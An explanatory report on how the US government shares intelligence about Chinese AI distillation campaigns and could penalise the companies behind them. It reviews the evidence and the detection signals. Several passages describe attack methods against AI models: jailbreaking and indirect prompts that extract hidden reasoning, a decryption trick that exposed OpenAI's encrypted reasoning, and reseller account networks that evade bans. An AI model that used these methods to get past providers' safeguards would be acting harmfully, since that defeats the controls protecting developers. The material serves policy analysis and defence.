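# How the US government shares intelligence on AI distillation campaigns, and how it could penalise the foreign companies behind them

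## What a distillation campaign is and what Washington has promised to do

Distillation is the training of one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. AI developers do it routinely, often with their own models. But since January 2025, American companies and officials have accused Chinese AI companies of using disguised accounts to collect millions of answers from American models, against the owners' terms, in order to train rival models. An organised collection of this kind is a distillation campaign. Official texts also use the terms "adversarial" and "industrial-scale" distillation. On 23 April 2026 the White House promised to share what it knows about such campaigns with American AI companies and to explore ways of holding the foreign actors accountable. How far it can do either depends on laws that Congress mostly wrote for other purposes, such as stopping hackers,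 controlling exports and freezing the assets of hostile states.

### How distillation works

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights", that turn a prompt into an answer one small piece of text at a time. Training adjusts those numbers. In distillation, the training material comes from a second model. The developer writes many prompts that call for the skill it wants to copy, sends them to the stronger model (the teacher) and stores each answer with its prompt. The developer then trains the weaker model (the student) on these pairs. At each point in an answer, the student assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and training shifts its parameters slightly to make the piece the teacher wrote more probable. After enough pairs, the student answers similar new prompts much as the teacher would.

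*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which large AI developers exchange security information, explains that authorised distillation, such as a company distilling its own model, can use the teacher model's internal probabilities and activations. An outsider usually gets only text, so the result depends on how many answers the outsider can collect and how much computing power is available to train on them.

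CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study from a Washington think tank, describes four uses of a teacher besides copying its answers: it can write new practice material, lay out its reasoning, clean errors and duplicates out of data the developer already holds, or grade the student's own attempts. Grading matters because much of today's training consists of giving a model hard problems and rewarding it when it succeeds, which requires a way to judge success. A sum is easy to check, but it takes a very capable model to check whether a large program still works in every detail after translation into another programming language. Campaigns are hard to detect because a request to grade or tidy something looks ordinary, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that every method on its own list also has innocent uses.

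Developers want the teacher's written reasoning as well as its final answers. Before answering a difficult question, current models write out intermediate steps, their "chain of thought". If the answer to a competition problem is 204, a student trained only on that answer learns one fact, while a student trained on forty lines of working can imitate the method, perhaps including the correction of a mistake. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung (2026) calls this step-by-step reasoning the most expensive capability to build and the one on which American laboratories lead most clearly. American providers typically hide the full chain of thought from users. Campaigns try to get it anyway, by "jailbreaking" (writing prompts that push a model past its restrictions) or by indirect requests, such as asking the model to correct a piece of reasoning or to explain in full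 how it arrived at a grade.

The White House acknowledges in its memorandum that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they can look comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost (quoted in Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models*, 2026). Toner (2026) told the Senate the day before the memorandum appeared that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers, but that several other factors, including genuine innovation, matter at least as much.

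### Accepted and contested uses

Distillation itself is an accepted technique. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, distilled its premium model into smaller ones that anyone can download. OpenAI offers its business customers tools for distilling its models into custom versions. The Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop Olmo 3, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). According to a Reuters investigation, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, distillation is not illegal, though some ways of doing it may be.

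The dispute is over closed models, which users can reach only through the owner's service and on the owner's terms. The Frontier Model Forum considers distillation authorised if it happens inside one company or under a permissive licence, and adversarial if the collector relies on covert or indirect access, often in breach of the owner's terms. CNAS also requires that the extraction be for a foreign adversary or for companies under that adversary's jurisdiction. The difference matters when one American company distils another's models. Elon Musk testified in his case against OpenAI that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some degree and that AI companies generally distil one another, according to the legal think tank LawAI. If OpenAI had not agreed to it, xAI's conduct would be at least doubtful under the Forum's definition but would fall outside CNAS's.

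The administration has taken the narrower position, aimed at foreign companies. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, has repeatedly called legitimate distillation vital to open AI development. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that separating legitimate from illegitimate distillation could let the government act against particular Chinese companies without restricting the open-weight models that many American businesses rely on. The distinction also means that officials have to show that a company distilled without permission and at scale, not just that it used distillation.

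### The path of a request

American providers do not offer their leading closed models in China, so a campaign starts by hiding who is sending the requests. For example, a developer might want a hundred thousand worked solutions to programming problems. Its engineers write software that produces the prompts in bulk and sends them through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model and receive answers. The requests go first to a transfer station, a grey-market reseller that passes them on to a US model and hides their source. The station spreads them across a large stock of accounts, some under false identities and some bought from others, so that no single account stands out. Each request then leaves from a rented server, often in Hong Kong or Singapore. To the American provider, it appears to come from an ordinary customer in a permitted place,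 so the provider's systems return an answer, which travels back by the same route. The developer discards the poor answers and adds the rest to its training set.

Transfer stations sell access to AI models openly. CNAS found storefronts on the Chinese shopping platforms Taobao and Xianyu, where the leading reseller of access to Claude, Anthropic's model, had made more than 50,000 sales. Many buyers only want help with code or a translation, and their traffic helps hide the bulk collection happening alongside it. When a provider closes one account in a network, another replaces it. Anthropic calls these networks "hydra clusters", and one ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Closing accounts makes a campaign more expensive, but resellers already budget for it, and one operator, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its normal operating expenses.

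A developer can also run its own pool of accounts or go through a legitimate routing service such as OpenRouter, which gives customers a single entry point to many companies' models and may present its own credentials instead of the customer's. Another option is a cloud platform. A request for Claude on Amazon's service goes to Amazon, not to Anthropic, and Amazon promises customers not to show their prompts and answers to the companies that made the models. If a campaign is split across several of these routes, each company sees only part of it.

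An intermediary cannot hide the prompt from whoever hosts the model, because the model has to process it to answer. The host therefore has the text of the requests but may not know who the real customer is. The reseller may know, but has strong reasons not to disclose it. An intelligence agency might be able to link the requests to the customer, and much of the case for government sharing rests on that possibility.

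### The memorandum of April 2026

Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed the memorandum and addressed it to the heads of federal departments and agencies. The office lists it as NSTM-4, the fourth in a series of National Science and Technology Memoranda that also covers research budgets and nuclear power in space. (CNAS and some others wrongly expand the letters as "National Security", which overstates the document's weight.) The memorandum took effect the day it was issued, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. It names no company, but states that the government has information indicating that foreign entities, "principally based in China", run deliberate campaigns against US models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

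Four commitments follow. LatestLY's *US Flags Industrial-scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms*, a report from the Indian news agency ANI, reproduces them in full.

The administration has promised to share information with US AI companies about foreign attempts at unauthorised, industrial-scale distillation, "including the tactics employed and actors involved". Because the promise covers "information" rather than "intelligence", an agency can keep it with an unclassified notice, and three agencies published one in September. The commitment does not specify which agency will share the information, how often, or whether "AI companies" includes the cloud platforms and routing services that carry part of the traffic.

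The science office's memorandum also promises to enable the private sector to coordinate better against the campaigns, but it provides no means of doing so. The main obstacle is legal uncertainty. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* points out that AI companies already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum but hold back because they are unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to share. The science office's promise does not resolve that uncertainty. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce it with guidance, and Congress could remove it with legislation.

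The administration will work with industry to develop best practices to "identify, mitigate, and remediate" industrial-scale distillation. Again, it has not named an agency to do this. CNAS proposed a centre inside the Commerce Department for the task. In October 2026, members of both parties put forward a bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

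Last, it will "explore a range of measures to hold foreign actors accountable". This is the weakest of the four promises, since an administration can explore measures for years without punishing anyone. Just Security's article took the vagueness as deliberate and useful, because a government that may impose sanctions, but need not, has something to bargain with. It reminded Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, of twenty years of ineffective American responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property. Uren also complained that the memorandum ignored the strongest tool available, export controls on advanced chips. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* made a similar point and called for specific accountability mechanisms. A possible penalty is useful in bargaining only while the other side thinks it may be imposed, and nearly six months later Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is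 Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported that the government had still put no company on its export blacklist over distillation.

None of the four commitments defines "industrial-scale", whether by number of accounts, volume of prompts or anything else. The omission matters a good deal for penalties, because a company facing one will want to know which rule it broke, but it hardly matters for sharing warnings.

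### The agencies

The science office can set a direction, but the information and the legal powers lie elsewhere in the government.

- The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence. It also runs a Cybersecurity Collaboration Center that passes threat information to defence contractors, largely in unclassified form.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps companies and civilian agencies protect their networks.
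- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates federal crimes and foreign espionage inside the United States.
- The Commerce Department contains the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. BIS keeps the Entity List of foreign parties that may not receive US-controlled goods, software or technology without a licence.
- The Treasury administers financial sanctions. It is fairly new to AI, but Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that an executive order has put it in charge of a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.
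- The State Department handles protests to Beijing and warnings to other governments.
- The Justice Department prosecutes crimes and shares the enforcement of antitrust law with the Federal Trade Commission.

### Chronology

- January 2025: OpenAI accuses the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling its models. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, speaks of "substantial evidence", as Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, recalls.
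- February 2026: Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of campaigns against Claude. OpenAI writes to a House committee about continuing attempts by DeepSeek.
- 22 to 24 April 2026: The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances H.R. 8283 (the Huizenga bill), which would authorise sanctions. The White House issues NSTM-4. The State Department reportedly tells its diplomats to warn other governments and sends a formal message to Beijing.
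- June 2026: Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, reports that the White House held back from listing the company to avoid raising tensions with China.
- July 2026: Kratsios accuses Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its own Kimi K3, according to Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*; Moonshot credits changes in its model's design. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent writes that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" where distillation crosses into theft.
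- 8 September 2026: The NSA, CISA and the FBI issue a joint advisory that names six Chinese companies.
- November and December 2026: A BIS rule, in effect from 19 November, restricts overseas data centres that supply large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies, as Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, describes. On 23 November the Commerce Department adds seven companies to the Entity List, all of them Southeast Asian, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In early December congressional leaders agree to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill, Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports.

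## The evidence against the Chinese companies, and how far it goes

An accusation of distillation usually combines three claims: that someone collected answers from American models in bulk while hiding their identity, that a particular Chinese company was responsible, and that the answers explain why the company's models have become so good. The published evidence for the collection is strong. The evidence about who was responsible is more uneven, and outsiders can check very little of what either side says about how much the answers helped.

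### What the American companies recorded

Most of the public numbers come from Anthropic, which can see the requests sent to its own service, Claude. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which Anthropic published on 23 February, gave the first detailed figures. It reported over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. DeepSeek's requests were unusual, though. It asked Claude to grade answers against a marking scheme, to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, and to find acceptable wording for questions that Chinese censors would block. An ordinary customer might do any of these things once, so Anthropic looked for variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times,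 across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

OpenAI had written to the House China committee eleven days earlier. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and of using new, disguised methods to get past OpenAI's defences. In a more specific passage quoted by Just Security, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees "developed code to access U.S. AI models and obtain outputs for distillation". Mahmood, a witness before the same committee in April, said Google and xAI had made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

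The later counts are much larger. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* recounts that in June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By 10 September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had put Alibaba's count at 151 million for May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million in a day. The two periods overlap, so the figures should not be added together. The table compares the February and September counts.

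| Company | February count | September count | Conduct Anthropic described in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million, May to July | Made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and used the transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July | Passed its own customers' requests to Claude and kept at least some of the exchanges |
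| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July | Did the same with selected users of outside coding tools |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | none | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | Recorded Claude's reasoning, then had Claude clean it for training the GLM models |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | none | Ran a reselling service through a shell company |
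| SenseTime | none | none | Bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, four-fifths of them Alibaba's, but they can't all be counted as training examples. Moonshot used Claude to answer some requests from customers who thought they were using its Kimi model, including almost 300,000 in one ten-day period. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its internal systems for developing models.

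On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported another, smaller case. OpenAI sends its models' hidden reasoning to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next request. The operators copied a block from one conversation into another and asked the model there to decrypt it and write it out. OpenAI saw a small number of these requests from 1 July, then 16,000 from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. It had stopped the campaign by 28 July and eventually found more than 15,000 users with similar prompts. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* pointed out that OpenAI did not reveal how often the attempts succeeded or which models they targeted.

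Independent researchers confirmed the weakness in August. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* showed that they could get a weaker model to write out a stronger model's encrypted reasoning at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had used a version of this method against Claude. Two competitors have described the same method from separate records, and resellers openly advertised the access, so it is hard to doubt that bulk, disguised collection took place.

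### Who was behind the accounts

In February Anthropic gave some of its reasons for naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It compared network addresses, the technical data attached to requests, and the servers the requests came from. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and matched the data attached to Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it relied on similar data and confirmed that the timing fitted the company's public product plans. It also saw nearly half of MiniMax's traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. Data that point to a named employee are much better evidence than timing, because many innocent customers also switch to a new model on its first day.

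Reselling makes the evidence harder to interpret. Anthropic found that some accounts serving Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so several companies may be behind one account. A company can also train on Claude's answers without sending Claude any requests, as SenseTime did by buying transcripts. And a phrase such as "operators affiliated with Alibaba" does not identify who in a very large group ordered the work or knew about it.

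OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but was not sure that all the operators belonged together. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, found no technical evidence for the attribution in OpenAI's post, and OpenAI told him it would share nothing more "for security reasons". The method does not identify the operators either, since the independent researchers were running their own tests in early July, when OpenAI first noticed the activity.

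Neither company has published the logs, so outside readers have to take the attributions largely on trust. Publishing the full evidence would show the operators how to avoid detection next time. Both companies compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic also argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. Those interests don't justify dismissing the findings, but they are a reason to want an outside check.

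### What the September advisory adds

The US government backed the accusations on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies allege that six companies have extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) since at least late 2024. The report covers each company separately.

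- DeepSeek has run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to train R1 and V3. The agencies list twelve Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models as sources, for skills that range from legal work to creative writing.
- Moonshot has distilled American models since at least mid-2025, including GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3. Its list has eighteen entries.
- Alibaba used Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve software engineering, customer-service dialogue and image creation.
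- MiniMax drew on Claude and Gemini models in late 2025 for its M2 model. It also tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product.
- StepFun used nine Claude and GPT models between late 2025 and early 2026 to improve the coding and agent skills of Step 4.
- Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop step-by-step reasoning, as Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises.

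CNN wrote that the advisory put more evidence behind the American complaints. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, said the advisory provided no evidence. The agencies specified models, time periods and skills that earlier official statements had not, and described typical signs of a campaign that companies could look for. But they published no data that would let an outsider confirm who was behind a campaign, and did not explain how they reached their conclusions.

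It is also unclear how much the advisory relies on the American companies' own reports. Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so where the agencies agree with Anthropic, they may be repeating its findings. They must also have other sources, since they name StepFun, which Anthropic's disclosures don't mention, and cover models from four American developers.

Some details in the agencies' list for Moonshot look careless. It includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 as an open-weight model under a permissive licence, so Moonshot could train on its answers without a false account or a transfer station. It also lists "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana" separately, although the second is a nickname for the first. The agencies seem to have listed every American model whose outputs they believe Moonshot used, including at least one that it was free to use, so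 the length of the list is a poor measure of misconduct.

The dates in the DeepSeek entry are a more serious problem. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. At most three of the twelve models that supposedly helped train them were available by then: GPT-4, GPT-4o and "GPT-4 Mini", if that means GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Grok 4 in July, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

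Later versions explain part of this. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. If the agencies meant the whole R1 and V3 families, every model on the list could have contributed to some version. But they also date the collection to "between late 2024 and mid-2025", before Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out, so either the period or the list must be wrong. The MiniMax entry has a milder version of the problem, because Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, some weeks after M2 came out, though in time for an update in December.

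These slips weaken the advisory as evidence about the original R1, the model that first alarmed Washington, though they do not show that DeepSeek is innocent. The three listed sources that fit R1's release date are not reasoning models, and the list omits OpenAI's o1, the leading American reasoning model of the time. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but DeepSeek's technical report presented the figure as the cost of the final training run alone.

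The advisory's most serious political claim is that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". In US intelligence writing, "likely" conventionally means a probability of about 55 to 80 per cent. Awareness would not mean that Beijing ordered or paid for the campaigns, and the agencies do not allege that it did either.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

The accusation about Kimi K3 is the most disputed. On 22 July 2026 Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had distilled Fable, then Anthropic's best generally available model, through an internal platform that switched quickly between ways of reaching American models. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. Johnson noted that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew that K3 had been distilled from Fable. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US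 claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers quickly objected to the lack of evidence.

Their main objection is that Moonshot had too little time. Fable became publicly available on 1 July, and Moonshot presented K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute argued that nobody could collect that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks, according to Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?*. This is a good argument against K3 being mainly a copy of Fable, but Fable could still have made a smaller contribution. Developers teach a model many specific skills late in training, and Moonshot could have used some of Fable's answers at that stage.

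Anthropic's own findings do little to support the White House. Only one case in Anthropic's September report involved Fable, and the company was Zhipu, which gave up on Fable after the model's safeguards got in the way. The Moonshot traffic in the report went mostly to Opus, an older line of Claude models. The report covers only selected cases, so it doesn't rule out that Moonshot extracted data from Fable. The agencies may also know of requests that went through a cloud platform or of transcripts that a reseller sold. But when they repeated in September that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable data, they gave no such explanation.

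K3's own answers provide some evidence. Users circulated a screenshot in which it introduced itself as Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of responses, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that Claude's writing got into K3's training data, but it doesn't show whether that writing came from Fable or earlier Claude models, or whether Moonshot collected it deliberately or picked it up from text that others had posted online. Anthropic's September findings also raise the possibility that some of the answers from "Kimi" were really Claude's, if Moonshot was silently passing some customers' requests to Claude that summer.

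Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* suggested that OpenAI's models might also have contributed to K3. But the peak OpenAI recorded came more than a week after K3's release, too late to have contributed to the version Moonshot launched.

### What Chinese documents show

In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents that Chinese organisations had written themselves, in a report published by The Straits Times. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. In April 2025 Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller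 Qwen models. In February 2026 Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan published a paper on using GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate programming agents.

The organisations described this work themselves, so readers don't have to rely on a competitor or an unnamed intelligence source. Their descriptions show that distilling American models is a normal practice in Chinese industry and universities. But they contain no evidence of false accounts or transfer stations, and ten thousand examples is a tiny number compared with the volumes Anthropic reported. Of the six companies in the advisory, only Alibaba appears in the research that Reuters described, and a published paper on smaller Qwen models does not establish that Alibaba ran a covert campaign a year later.

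The documents also provide some evidence about Beijing's role. Chinese policies encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper, and eight government agencies included guidance on it in a package for manufacturers in January 2026. Reuters found no instruction to distil American models. One person told Reuters that Chinese developers had recently asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins. If so, Chinese officials know of the issue now, but this does not prove what they knew in 2024 or 2025.

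### The Chinese reply

The Chinese government rejects all the accusations. After the advisory, the Commerce Ministry called them groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. CNN reported that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning also spoke of "unfounded accusations". In private, however, Chinese officials told their American counterparts at a meeting in Chengdu in July that they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, according to a US official quoted by The Straits Times. They made no concrete commitments.

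The Commerce Ministry also says that many US companies have distilled Chinese models. Chen and Li repeat this without giving an example. It may well be true, but many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so an American company seldom needs to disguise itself to distil them. The countercharge is therefore a good reply to anyone who calls distillation itself theft, but a weaker one to a complaint about stolen credit cards and thousands of false accounts.

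The companies have responded more carefully than the ministries. In September, a Wall Street Journal guide carried by the Hindustan Times observed that none of the accused companies had directly denied distillation. Alibaba did not immediately answer a request for comment on the 151 million exchanges, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Moonshot credits K3's gains to design changes rather than distillation. That explanation could be true even if Moonshot collected every exchange that Anthropic attributes to it.

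### How much distillation helped

One American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. The three agencies infer from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is "the critical core" of the six companies' development. The scale shows how much the companies wanted the answers, but it doesn't establish how much their models improved as a result.

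An Anthropic executive said in July that distillation had helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months to roughly six to nine months. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute also show a shrinking gap. The best Chinese open-weight models now match closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. These tests cannot show why the gap shrank, because better engineering, more chips and distillation would all narrow it.

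Several American researchers doubt the official account. The Hindustan Times reports that Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive with no obvious reason to defend the Chinese companies, thinks distillation may have helped them earlier but is not the main reason for their recent advances. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI told Punto Informatico that distillation mostly transfers a model's style. He thinks performance like Fable's depends on reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success on hard problems), which would be too slow and expensive to do through a competitor's API. He argued that if distillation were enough, everyone would have a model like K3.

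People disagree partly because they define distillation differently. Lambert is persuasive about copying answers. But Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build the environments in which its models practise, and that Zhipu used Claude to judge outputs and write tasks. Such work supports reinforcement learning without calling Claude at every training step. Cost may also matter less than Lambert suggests to a company that can send nearly 3 million requests a day through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic adds that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, though it does not say how large those gains were.

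Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whose position is between the two camps, told Lin that blocking distillation would mainly affect post-training, the stage that refines a model for particular tasks, and so slow the smaller releases between flagship models. The flagships depend more on computing power for the first, largest stage of training. This fits most of the evidence, which suggests that answers from American models can improve a Chinese model considerably, but that the company must first build a strong model.

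A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the American answers, but only the Chinese companies have the data to do that. The next best test would be to cut off access and see whether progress slows. Zhipu's GLM-5.5, planned for November, is already late. But US restrictions on overseas data centres took effect that same month, and a Reuters source expected them to delay the model further, so even a marked slowdown would be difficult to attribute to efforts to stop distillation.

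## What the government can tell AI companies

To defend itself against a distillation campaign, an AI company needs a detail it can look up in its own records while the campaign is still running, such as a payment trail or a block of network addresses. The evidence does not have to be strong enough for a court. American intelligence agencies may hold such details, but before sharing them they have to remove whatever would expose the source, which leaves the company with less to look up.

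### What an agency may know that a company does not

A model provider sees the requests and how each account paid, but it usually can't see who owns the reseller behind the accounts, what the final customer is planning, or what the same people are doing on a competitor's service. An intelligence agency may learn these things from intercepted messages, financial records or an informant.

Some details in the September advisory seem to come from that kind of access. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that Chinese companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect a provider's countermeasures. These checks presumably run on the companies' own machines after the answers arrive, where no American provider would see them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies also described how StepFun spread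 its sessions across a pool of employees' accounts. Other details, such as MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model, had been public since Anthropic's February report. Anthropic already knew these, but they may have been useful to a smaller provider.

The agencies will probably collect more intelligence. In June, President Trump ordered the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technologies that threaten US security or competitiveness (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026).

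### From an intercept to an unclassified notice

Suppose the NSA intercepts a message from an engineer at a Chinese AI developer to a reseller. The engineer asks for 3,000 new accounts by Monday, explains that the team will use them to collect worked programming problems from a model due out that week, and names the payment company that will cover the subscriptions. The NSA's analysts classify their report because readers could work out whose messages the agency can read.

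Executive Order 13526, which governs classified information, lets authorised officials declassify a report, but declassifying this one would reveal the intercept. The agency would more likely keep the original classified and write a "tearline", a short version that conveys the substance without identifying the source or method. The tearline might state that accounts opened since a certain date and paid for through a certain company are probably collecting programming answers for a Chinese developer. It would omit the engineer and the Monday deadline, and perhaps the reseller too, if only a few people knew about the arrangement.

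NSA reports normally replace an American company's name with a phrase such as "a US company" to protect Americans' privacy, so an official may have to get the name restored before anyone can warn the company. Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in 2022, permits signals intelligence on foreign trade secrets only to protect national security, not to give American companies a commercial advantage. Officials could easily justify passing on a payment trail that leads to fraudulent accounts, but they would find it harder to justify giving a foreign developer's release schedule to its American competitors, even if both appeared in the same message.

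Once the text is unclassified, the agency marks how far recipients may pass it on. Most cybersecurity teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that FIRST, an international association of such teams, maintains:

- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only, such as the people in a meeting.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT allows sharing inside the recipient's organisation with those who need to know.
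- TLP:AMBER also allows sharing with the organisation's clients, if they need the information to protect themselves.
- TLP:GREEN allows sharing within the wider security community, but not in public.
- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit.

The labels are separate from classification and have no legal force of their own. Recipients respect them because a company that leaked would stop receiving notices. The choice of label also affects who sees a notice. An AMBER notice to an AI developer might never reach the cloud platform that also hosts its model, because the platform is not the developer's client. The agency would have to send the notice to the platform separately.

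The tearline in the invented case would probably carry an AMBER label, because the reseller would change payment companies the day the tearline became public. At the American provider, a fraud analyst searches for accounts that paid through the named company and finds, say, 400. Of these, 350 signed up within hours of one another and send variations of the same programming prompt. The other 50 belong to ordinary customers. The analyst then searches for the shared prompt and finds another 900 accounts that paid in other ways. The analyst starts with the government's tip but relies on the provider's own records to identify the campaign's accounts.

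### What the September advisory gave companies

The agencies marked the September advisory TLP:CLEAR, so anyone could read it, including the six accused companies. The label is for information with "minimal or no foreseeable risk of misuse", according to the standard wording in FBI, CISA, NSA and NCSC-UK's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026). WaterISAC, which passes security warnings to American water utilities, forwarded the advisory to its members and suggested that they ask AI suppliers how they detect account abuse. Few of those members can do anything about distillation, but a public notice also reaches small AI companies that no agency would think to call.

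The October advisory on Chinese hacking shows how much more specific an official warning can be. The agencies listed the software flaws that the hackers exploited and supplied files of technical indicators in STIX, a standard format that security software can read directly. A company could load the files and begin searching its network the same day. The signs of distillation are mostly habits of use, which each provider has to translate into its own measurements. Help Net Security lists the main ones from the September advisory:

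- An account runs around the clock, without the pauses and variation of a human user.
- A new subscription reaches its maximum usage almost at once.
- The balance between subscription use and API use is abnormal.
- Accounts in a pool behave in a coordinated way.
- The identifying data attached to an account's requests suddenly changes.

Round-the-clock use is a weaker sign than it was, because many honest customers now leave AI agents running overnight. Coordination is harder to explain innocently, especially alongside the similar registration and payment details that SecureWorld also mentions.

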